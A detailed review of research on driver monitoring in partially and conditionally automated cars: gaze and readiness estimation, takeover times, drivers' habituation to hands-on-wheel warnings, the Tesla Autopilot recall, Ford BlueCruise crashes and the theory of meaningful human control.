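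In *EyeCue*, Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) combine the driver's gaze with video of what she can see, reasoning that a fixed stare at a red light means something different from a fixed stare at a parked van on an open road. Their software correctly classed 74.38% of recorded clips as attentive or distracted, at least seven percentage points more than any of the 11 other methods they tried. Its accuracy stayed above 70% across different roads, weather and times of day. The 3,662 clips came from four existing sets of driving recordings, and Zhang and colleagues added the distraction labels to most of these sets afterwards. For the clips they labelled, the score measures agreement with labellers who could not know what the driver had been thinking.

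An accuracy of 74% is also too low for a warning. If a car made one such judgement a minute and its errors were equally common for attentive and distracted drivers, an attentive driver would get about 15 false warnings an hour. Euro NCAP suggests no more than one in 20 hours for visual distraction. A manufacturer could make the car wait for several positive results in a row before warning the driver, but it would then miss short lapses.

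Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, had a much larger sample and knew what their drivers were doing. In a simulator, 685 people drove on an empty highway and through a busy town, with and without a memory task in which they listened to letters and pressed a button when one recurred. Two calibrated cameras tracked their eyes in steady indoor light. The researchers had excluded another 183 participants whose eye recordings were too poor or who had not performed the memory task adequately.

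Gaze measures were most accurate at distinguishing town from highway driving, averaging 82%. They were less accurate at detecting whether the driver was doing the memory task, for which a questionnaire after the drive worked better, reaching 81% on the highway. Gaze matched the drivers' own ratings of their mental load in town but not on the highway, where people mainly use Level 2 assistance.

Other sensors have produced higher accuracy figures. *A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* cites a wristband that identified distraction from the electrical activity of the skin with 94.81% accuracy. That figure comes from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of their data and test on it, so it says little about how well the device would work on a hot day in traffic. The driver would also have to wear the wristband. Some new camera systems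 do not try to detect distraction while the driver is facing the road. The one in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision*, from January 2026, registers distraction only when the driver's eyes or head stay turned away for long enough.

### What looking away still predicts

Gaze still has some value as a proxy. Long looks away from the road are associated with crashes and near-crashes, both in the everyday driving research behind the two-second limit and on the Volvo track.

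The counts here are worked out from the percentages that Victor and colleagues give for experiment 3. Between ten and five seconds before the obstacle, 17 of the 60 drivers looked away from the road at least once, and nine of them (53%) crashed. Of the 43 who kept their eyes on the road throughout, seven (16%) crashed. Drivers who looked away were therefore about three times as likely to crash, which is a strong signal for something so easy to measure. The sample is too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but it is clear enough that looking away is a good reason to worry about a driver and that watching the road is only weak reassurance.

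Whether correcting a driver's gaze reduces the danger is less certain. The experiments cannot show this, because the only drivers without reminders were in a car that braked by itself, so there is no crash rate to compare. Looking away may cause a crash directly, by making the driver miss something. It may also be a symptom of trusting the car too much, in which case a warning would bring her eyes back to the road without changing what she expects the car to do.

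How long a driver takes to respond to a warning might reveal more than whether she looks up. A car that issues warnings and tracks the driver's eyes can already measure this time. Tivesten and colleagues propose that a car could limit or switch off assistance when it detects a poorly engaged driver. Regulation 171 sets deadlines for a response but does not distinguish between a driver who looks up at once and one who waits until just before the next warning.

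## Readiness: whether a driver can take over in time

Whether a driver responds quickly enough depends on how much time she has. Suppose she is reading on a tablet while an ALKS drives at 110 km/h, and she needs 15 seconds to put the tablet down, take the wheel and find out what the traffic around her is doing. If the car issues a transition demand a minute before her motorway exit, she has 45 seconds to spare. If the system fails with a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, she has five seconds and cannot take over in time.

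The driver is in the same state in both cases, and a car approved under Regulation 157 would class her as available each time, because availability depends only on her position and responsiveness. Readiness also depends on what she would have to deal with and how soon. She is ready if she needs less time to take over and deal with it than she has.

Some published definitions of readiness leave out the situation. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi, 2024) cites an ISO definition that treats readiness as a condition of the driver that affects how well she can resume driving. It also describes a model by Marberger and colleagues that compares the time a driver needs for a safe takeover with the time available. They call the result "driver availability" rather than readiness. Their comparison is more useful to a car than the ISO definition,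 because the driver's condition alone cannot explain why the same reader is ready for the exit but not for the lorry.

### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time, the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from these studies, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

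To find out what lengthens the time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s* |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
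| A request to take over instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s* |

*Five or fewer studies.

The first row shows that drivers who had more time took over more slowly. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to take over from her motivation to do so quickly. A driver with plenty of time may check her mirrors and adjust her seat first. The longest average in the collection, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

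The same thing happens when nothing is urgent. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) had 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitor the system until the car prompted them to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver had no reason to hurry, so she may have been able to take over in less than 25.7 seconds.

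### Ten seconds

Under Regulation 157, an ALKS must normally wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it begins its automatic stop. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is less than a third of that. However, crashes are most likely among the slowest drivers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that one cannot tell from their averages how much time is safe. The averages also exclude participants who never reacted.

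Practice also shortens the measured takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car issues a takeover request once a month will get much less practice. Only five of the studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review that repeats the 2.72-second average, notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

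Two earlier reviews, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, did propose figures. One concluded that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and the other that ten seconds seemed adequate. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the British government's website, says that an ALKS driver must take over within ten seconds and has to build up her awareness of the traffic after the request. The regulation allows her more time than that, because she can still take over after the automatic stop has begun. Except after a severe failure, the car will usually just stop if she responds too slowly.

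### What recovers after the first touch

Takeover time ends when the driver first uses the controls, which may be well before she understands the traffic. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath also measured the later steps. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a motorway simulator. One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read articles on a tablet and one played Tetris, chosen because it is hard to stop playing.

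The table shows when 90% of highly distracted drivers had completed each step, with the ten-second minimum from Regulation 157 for comparison.

| Time after the request | Step | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 s | First look at the road | 110–145 m |
| 6–7 s | Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 215–255 m |
| 7–8 s | Automation switched off | 255–290 m |
| 10 s | *An ALKS may begin its stop* | 360 m |
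| 12–15 s | First looks at the mirror and speedometer | 435–540 m |

Most of these drivers would have taken over before an ALKS could begin its stop, but some would then have driven for several seconds without checking a mirror. They checked a mirror up to five seconds later than people who had been driving manually. Drivers who had only been monitoring the automation also reacted later than manual drivers, so watching the road did not fully make up for not driving.

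A first look at the mirror is itself only a proxy for awareness, and a driver who plans to stay in her lane may not need to look right away. Each drive also lasted only about five minutes, much shorter than a typical motorway trip.

Steering takes longer still to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tested 37 drivers in a simulator where the automation switched off either every six minutes or, in a separate drive, when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Either way, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, long enough for a car at 130 km/h to travel about 1.4 kilometres. From about ten seconds after the handover, they steered more steadily if it had come at the regular interval. That may be because they expected it, but the other handovers also came when drivers were distracted, so the experiment cannot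 separate the effects of surprise and distraction.

Closing in on the car in front is more serious than drifting a little within the lane for half a minute, which is often harmless. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads and reviewed them to find 6,206 in which the driver was just keeping her lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

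This shows that the danger often peaks after the point at which takeover-time studies stop measuring. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. They may have taken over because the gap was closing too fast, and braking takes a moment to reverse that.

A quick takeover is not always a good one. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who had little time to take over responded fast but braked or steered too hard. A system that rated drivers by response time alone would rate these takeovers highly.

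### Readiness scores and the people who rate them

The only way to measure how well a driver would take over is to hand over control, so researchers train software to estimate it. The software uses a model to turn inputs, such as video of the driver, into a readiness score. To train and test it, researchers need a "ground truth", a set of examples for which they treat the answer as known. Getting these examples is the hard part, because few drivers in ordinary traffic face a takeover at the moment researchers want to assess.

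*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) used human ratings to measure readiness. Deo and Trivedi filmed 11 drivers in a Tesla Model S that was steering itself on Californian freeways, and cut the film into 260 clips of 30 seconds. Five raters who knew the Tesla system scored "the readiness of the driver to take-over control" from 1 to 5 for every two seconds of video. All five rated 20 of the clips, and two rated each of the other 240.

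Some raters were stricter than others, so Deo and Trivedi adjusted the scores to a common range and averaged them to get what they called the Observable Readiness Index. Their software extracted the driver's gaze, hands, posture and feet from each frame, and a neural network used the last two seconds of this data to predict the index. Its predictions were off by 0.449 points on average.

After the adjustment, agreement was moderate between individual raters and good for the average of all five. This shows that people look for similar signs of readiness, but they could all be wrong about which signs matter, and the study did not check the ratings against actual takeovers. The raters also watched the driver's body and feet without a forward view of the road, so they could not judge whether she was ready for any particular road situation.

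Kazemi and colleagues later used the same method. Two people rated 15 clips of about 12 seconds each, showing only the driver's face. The model's average error was smaller, at 0.363 points. But the people in the clips had been told to look at particular parts of the car, so the ratings probably reveal little about readiness to drive.

Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, used three cameras to film the head, hands and posture of 30 drivers in a simulator. Two expert reviewers judged whether the driver was "ready" or "not ready" at the end of each clip, about two seconds after a request to take over. The paper's summary gives the model's accuracy as 95.8%, but its detailed results list that figure as the precision, a related measure, and give the accuracy as 95.4%. Answering "not ready" every time would have scored about 60%, so the model did learn to predict the reviewers' judgments.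 However, Rezaei and Azarmi appear to have split their data by video rather than by driver, in which case many of the drivers in the test data were also in the training data.

An older system by Braunagel and colleagues was 79% accurate, according to Kazemi and colleagues, so about one in five of its predictions was wrong. It used the driver's gaze and other activities, and the complexity of the traffic. According to Deo and Trivedi, its ground truth was the quality of takeovers that drivers had performed in a simulator. The 79% is more informative than Driver-Net's 95% because it measures how well the system predicted what drivers did.

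Human ratings may still have some value. Kazemi and colleagues cite a simulator study by Kim and others in which drivers with higher readiness took over sooner and controlled the car better. A developer could use ratings to build a first version of an estimator, then test it on real takeovers.

### The hazard or the driver

If readiness depends on the situation, changing the hazard should change how drivers take over even when their own state does not change. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) varied both the hazard and the driver's state. Their 38 participants, whose average age was 28, each experienced six takeovers in a simulator. In half of the takeovers, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there. In the other half, a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked the left lane. Before each takeover, the driver either had nothing else to do, held a conversation,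 or did a memory task that required recalling items heard two steps earlier.

The researchers recorded speed, braking and steering, and asked drivers how demanding each takeover had been. A wristband measured heart rhythm and the skin's electrical activity, and a forehead sensor measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They also tracked the drivers' eyes but reported those results separately.

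Takeovers lasted about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the vehicle, measured from the first touch of the controls until the driver had dealt with the hazard. Drivers also varied their speed more with the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task changed the average duration by less than half a second, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

The body signals did not follow the expected pattern either. Drivers rated the memory task as less demanding than having nothing to do, and their skin responded less often during both tasks. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car with nothing else to do is itself a strain, or that drivers may have neglected the tasks and watched the road. Either way, a monitoring system that treated a calm skin signal as a sign of "no distraction" would have been wrong here.

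The title somewhat overstates the result. Any driver takes longer to deal with a pedestrian who is still moving than with a stationary vehicle, so part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured duration. The pedestrian also always came earlier in the experiment, as the researchers acknowledge, so drivers may have been better prepared for the vehicle. The estimate for the memory task is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer. That range includes effects larger than that of holding a phone in the 2019 meta-analysis.

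Neither task required drivers to look away or hold anything, so the study gives no reason to stop checking for phones. It also compared average signals between conditions rather than testing whether an individual driver's signals predict how well she takes over. It does support the narrower conclusion that a score based only on the driver will miss much of what determines how a takeover goes.

### "I'm ready"

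A car could also ask drivers whether they are ready. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers cars that use language models to talk to their drivers. In its example, the driver is watching a film when the car nears roadworks. The car asks him to stop the film and check the road, and after a quick look he answers, "I'm ready." He may have understood the roadworks from that look, or he may only have done as he was told. His reply may express confidence in the car or a wish to cooperate, neither of which would help him steer through a narrowed lane.

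Feng separates four things that a single readiness score combines: whether the driver is looking at the road, understands what he sees, intends to step in, and can control the car. These can develop at different speeds. On the Volvo test track, drivers crashed while looking at the road, apparently because they did not expect to have to steer. The Tetris players in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, knew they had to take over, but many had their hands on the wheel before they had checked what was behind them.

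The reason a driver is not ready matters because different reasons call for different responses. A sound may be enough for a driver who is looking away, but one who is waiting for the car to brake needs to know that it will not. A driver who is still putting down a tablet needs more time. The car could not choose among these responses from a readiness score of 3 out of 5.

Asking the driver questions also changes the behavior being measured. If the car asks which lane is open, the driver will look at the lanes, and a gaze camera will record a look that the car prompted. The question also takes time and attention that the driver may need for the takeover. Feng therefore wants researchers to test whether engagement produced in this way predicts understanding and control, and to count how often a system wrongly declares a driver ready. Her paper is an analysis of existing research and does not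 include such a test.

### What a readiness score could add to a gaze check

A driver looking at the road with a laptop on her knees would pass a gaze check. A readiness score could account for the laptop, her posture and the position of her hands and feet. In Driver-Net, head direction alone matched reviewers' judgments of readiness 43% of the time, while head, hands and posture together matched them 87% of the time. This suggests that people who judge readiness rely on much more than where a driver is facing.

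A score based on real takeovers could estimate how many seconds a particular driver would need to take over in current traffic. Before a motorway exit, the car could compare that estimate with the time remaining, issue the transition demand earlier for a driver using a laptop, and prepare to stop if the driver was still not ready. Regulation 157 does not require such an estimate.

The comparison cannot be made for a hazard the car has not detected, because the car cannot calculate how long the driver has before reaching it. A Level 2 driver has to deal with such hazards. The car could still assume a standard emergency, such as an obstacle three seconds ahead, and estimate whether she would cope. But a driver who looked at the road with her hands free would probably score well, and on the Volvo track such drivers still crashed. To predict those crashes, the score would also have to include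 what the driver expected the car to do.

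## Adaptation: how drivers behave once they are monitored

An owner has far longer than the Volvo test drivers' half-hour to find out what triggers a warning and what stops it. If nudging the wheel is the easiest way to stop it, she will learn to do that. A nudge is decent evidence that the driver is actively driving, but less so once drivers have a reason to nudge the wheel just to stop the warning. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain by meeting it.

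### Cheating and habit

Some drivers knowingly defeat the monitor, for example by fixing a weight to the wheel or buying "privacy" glasses. Most adaptation involves no such intent. A driver may notice that a silent icon always appears well before the first sound, so she reads until the icon comes up, touches the wheel and goes back to reading. She could truthfully say that she responds to every warning. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another can slip into a similar habit.

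Engineers can more easily stop drivers from defeating a monitor with a weight than from responding to it out of habit. Carsten and colleagues describe the vigilance device that British rules require in train cabs, which sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing for a set time or if it detects "a single continuous activity". A weight left on the device's pedal therefore fails, because it holds the pedal down continuously. But a driver who presses the pedal out of habit passes, whether or not she is watching the signals. Carsten and colleagues doubted that the idea would work for Level 2 cars, since frequent requests would annoy drivers and answering them would take attention away from the road.

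Deliberate evasion of driver monitoring is still a concern in the United States. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports on a letter that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi sent to the transportation secretary in September. He cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He also asked whether regulators had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers using hats or sunglasses to interfere with it. The videos don't show how common this is, and some may be staged. A clip filmed from the next lane also doesn't show whether the driver had covered the camera or the camera had failed to detect the driver's closed eyes.

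### A month with Autopilot

The best evidence on habit comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. They drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 kilometres) with Autopilot switched on. The car used only steering torque to detect whether they were holding the wheel. It had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it.

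Autopilot's first warning was silent. An icon of two hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen and a blue light flashed, for up to about 15 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped one of these stages.

The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every five kilometres, and ended 98% of them at the silent stage.

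| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lock-outs, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |
| Share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

By week 4 the drivers were letting go of the wheel more often, but they rarely waited for the first sound before putting a hand back. They still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back after a warning began, but they let go again about a second sooner after it ended.

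Drivers may have learned some of this from how the sensor works. In 52% of the silent warnings for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel before the warning started, but was not turning it enough to register. A driver who holds the wheel as the manual asks and gets a warning anyway learns that holding it is not enough. Drivers ended two thirds of all warnings by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14% by rolling one of the thumb controls on the wheel, which also counted as engagement. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

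### Where drivers looked after a warning

Mueller and colleagues' figures could mean that drivers learned to satisfy the sensor. They could also mean that the warnings worked, because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones and the long ones became rarer. Multiplying the number of warnings by their average length gives about 62 minutes of warnings in week 1 and 60 minutes in week 4, so the total hardly changed but the average warning became shorter. That is probably a modest improvement.

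The drivers' gaze fits the first reading better. In the ten seconds before a silent warning to put their hands on the wheel, they looked at the road, mirrors or windows about 77% of the time. This fell to 56% during the warning, largely because they were looking at the screen that displayed it, and rose only to 74% in the ten seconds afterwards. The share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48% before the warning to 35% after it, but time spent on activities unrelated to driving fell only from 26% to 23%.

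These results come from 14 people, 12 of them men, and some drivers triggered far more warnings than others. Mueller and colleagues had no usable gaze data for about a third of the silent warnings, for reasons such as darkness or sunglasses. They also analysed only the seconds around each warning, so they cannot say whether drivers became more distracted over whole trips. Nobody drove without warnings, so it is possible that drivers would have done worse without them.

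### Hands on the wheel, attention elsewhere

A second IIHS study did cover whole stretches of motorway driving. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also used steering torque to detect hands on the wheel. Volvo's dealers updated its software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. The analysis covers about 8,600 miles, and the drivers drove without assistance more than 60% of the time.

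The table shows the share of time drivers spent on other tasks that needed their eyes and a hand, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming. The last column shows how often they had both hands off the wheel.

| Group | Weeks | Other activities, driving manually | Other activities, with Pilot Assist | Hands off, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
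| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| B | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| C | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2.0% |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with the assistance than without it, but eventually became less careful with it than without it. Drivers in Group C were busy with something else about a third of the time from the beginning. Yet they had at least one hand on the wheel, or steered with a leg, about 98% of the time, and the car checked only for contact with the wheel.

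Phone handling was a smaller part of this than one might expect. With Pilot Assist on, it rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time in group A but stayed below 1% in the other two groups. These figures exclude simply holding a phone, which group C did for 9% of its driving overall.

The percentages for groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. Group A used it for about an hour. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* publicised an earlier finding that drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. That finding came from an earlier version of group A's data, so it is not independent confirmation.

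Group C has the firmest figures, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. Its drivers had the latest software, in which warnings to hold the wheel became more urgent through changes of colour and sound, but they were still the most distracted. However, their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had stressed its limits, so the comparison cannot show what effect the new warnings had. Reagan and colleagues do show that drivers can be heavily distracted in a car that gives increasingly urgent warnings to keep a hand on the wheel.

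### Lock-outs

Lock-outs seem to change behaviour more than warnings do. In the Tesla study, lock-outs fell from nine in the first week to four, two and finally one. But only four of the 14 drivers had any, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects how one person learned. That driver also responded more quickly once the final stages began.

The penalty was not always clear. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lock-out. They may have missed the on-screen notice or not understood it.

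Lock-outs are common among owners too. Carsten and colleagues cite a 2022 IIHS survey in which 38% of Autopilot users and 44% of people who used General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise said the system had locked them out at some point. According to Mueller and colleagues, regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike lock-outs. This would explain why drivers in the Tesla study put up with more warnings but avoided lock-outs.

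It also exposes a weakness in any lock-out that depends on ignored warnings, such as the one in Regulation 171. A driver who responds to every first warning can keep letting her attention lapse all day without being locked out. Euro NCAP's version, which counts three distractions in half an hour, would be harder to avoid this way. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could consider how often it has already warned the driver on that trip, and start its warnings earlier. They had not tested either idea.

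### The Tesla recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla conceded that the controls on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had been investigating since 2021.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's own criteria for an engaged driver. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible before 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of these it had been visible for at least five seconds. A driver could therefore meet the criteria and still fail to respond to something in plain view. NHTSA selected these cases because they ended in crashes, so they do not show how often this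 happens.

The agency also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and concluded that Tesla had combined "a weak driver engagement system" with unusually permissive operation. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to correct its steering, and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot's design therefore discouraged any steering beyond the nudge the monitor required.

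Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would eventually lose access to Autosteer, among other changes. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but on the same day opened a new one into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse.

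The agency's own tests were more informative than the 20 crashes, which may have had many causes. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes a letter in which NHTSA told Tesla that when the cabin camera was covered, it could not "identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update. A driver could simply tape over the camera, and her first warning would apparently come no earlier than before the recall.

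By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure only counts installations, so it does not answer the agency's question. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query as of early December 2026. It also has two open investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. According to Claims Journal, these mainly concern how the car behaves in poor visibility and whether it breaks traffic laws.

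### What Ford's camera registered

A gaze-tracking camera should be harder to satisfy by reflex than a torque sensor. Ford's BlueCruise uses such a camera, and its drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Two fatal crashes in 2024 provide some evidence of what the camera registers when supervision fails. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, covers both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise struck a stationary vehicle at highway speed.

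The monitoring records from the two crashes differ sharply, according to *NTSB Sets March 31 Hearing on Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Particle.news' summary of the investigators' files. In San Antonio, the system logged the driver looking at the central screen for most of the last five seconds before the crash and issued two alerts to look ahead, but the driver did not brake. In Philadelphia, the system registered the driver's eyes as on the road, but a photo from two seconds before the impact appears to show a phone in the driver's hand. The NTSB concluded that alcohol impairment caused that driver's failure to respond.

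Ford could address the first failure with earlier or stronger warnings, or by having the car brake sooner for a distracted driver, which Euro NCAP now rewards. Stricter limits on looking away would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the camera detected no problem. The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, and it called for monitoring that detects distraction better. CBT News reports that the board believed both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

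Two crashes cannot show how often either failure occurs, or how often an alert makes someone look up and brake. A month-long study like the Tesla one, but with a gaze camera, would be more informative. If drivers adapt to a camera as they adapted to the torque sensor, they will learn how long they can look away and will look back just in time to avoid a warning. That would still be better than nudging the wheel, which a driver can do without looking up from her phone. To stop a gaze warning, she has to look at the road, where she may notice a hazard.

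### Safeguard ratings and crash data

IIHS began rating the safeguards on Level 2 systems in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of the first 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable one was Lexus's Teammate. Fortune (2024) names Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems as the marginal ones, and lists Tesla, Ford, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo among the makers of the poor ones.

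For a good rating, IIHS requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, and to give visible and audible warnings. The month-long studies support that combination. Group C's drivers could satisfy the Volvo's monitoring with one hand on the wheel and use the other for something else, which a gaze camera would often have detected. But the ratings assess how a system is designed, not whether people supervise it better.

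Crash data have not settled how monitoring affects safety. IIHS sees no clear safety benefit from assisted driving, but that view concerns the systems as a whole rather than monitoring in particular. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare similar drivers of similar cars under strict and lenient monitoring.

Crash records are too patchy to learn much from the Tesla recall, although it resembles an experiment of this kind because some two million cars received stricter software within a short time. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police report. Most other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes. Tesla's figures would probably omit a driver who looked up half a second too late and dented another car's bumper, though better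 monitoring is supposed to help such drivers.

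## Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing a monitored driver

The theory of meaningful human control addresses whether anyone had control of a car that crashed and whether the person in the driving seat deserves the blame. Better crash data could show whether driver monitoring prevents crashes, but they could not answer either of these questions.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners argued that putting a person somewhere in the chain of decisions does not guarantee that anyone can prevent a mistake or answer for it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory in 2018. A project at Delft University of Technology applied the theory to automated driving, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022)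 brings the results together. The paper mainly addresses the responsibility gap, in which something goes wrong and it is unclear who should have prevented it or should answer for it.

### Tracking and tracing

Traffic law has traditionally treated control as a driver's ability to steer the vehicle directly. Santoni de Sio and colleagues find this idea in the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968. Engineers and traffic psychologists often use John Michon's broader 1985 model, which divides driving into strategic planning (choosing a route), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking) and operational control (turning the wheel).

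In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue that Michon's model makes control too easy to claim. Someone who picks a destination and falls asleep could still count as having strategic control. Software could also count as being in control, although nobody can hold it responsible for a crash.

The 2018 theory instead sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system tracks people's reasons if its behaviour changes when their reasons do. Tracing requires someone, who may be a designer or a user, to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The "system" here includes the car, the driver, the road, the traffic rules and the institutions behind those rules.

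Tracing requires skill as well as knowledge, and the same person or group must have both the understanding and the responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how these can be split between the manufacturer and the driver of a "dual-mode" car, which a person can either drive or hand over to software. The manufacturer knows the car's limits but uses its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts it but overestimates the car, or her own ability to take over in time.

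Both conditions are matters of degree, and several people can meet them to different extents. The theory does not specify how much control a person needs before others may fairly blame her.

### From "brake now" to "get home safely"

To judge whether a car tracks people's reasons, we must know which reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on the car's behaviour. A proximal reason is simple and immediate, such as the driver's intention to brake now. A distal reason is more general and usually further away in time, such as her plan to get home safely. A society's norms and values, including speed limits and the duty to help people injured in a crash, are further along the scale.

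One movement can have several of these reasons. A car may move right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she wants an early night before work.

The scale helps explain the 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded well to his proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it failed to respond to his wish to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to react to its warnings.

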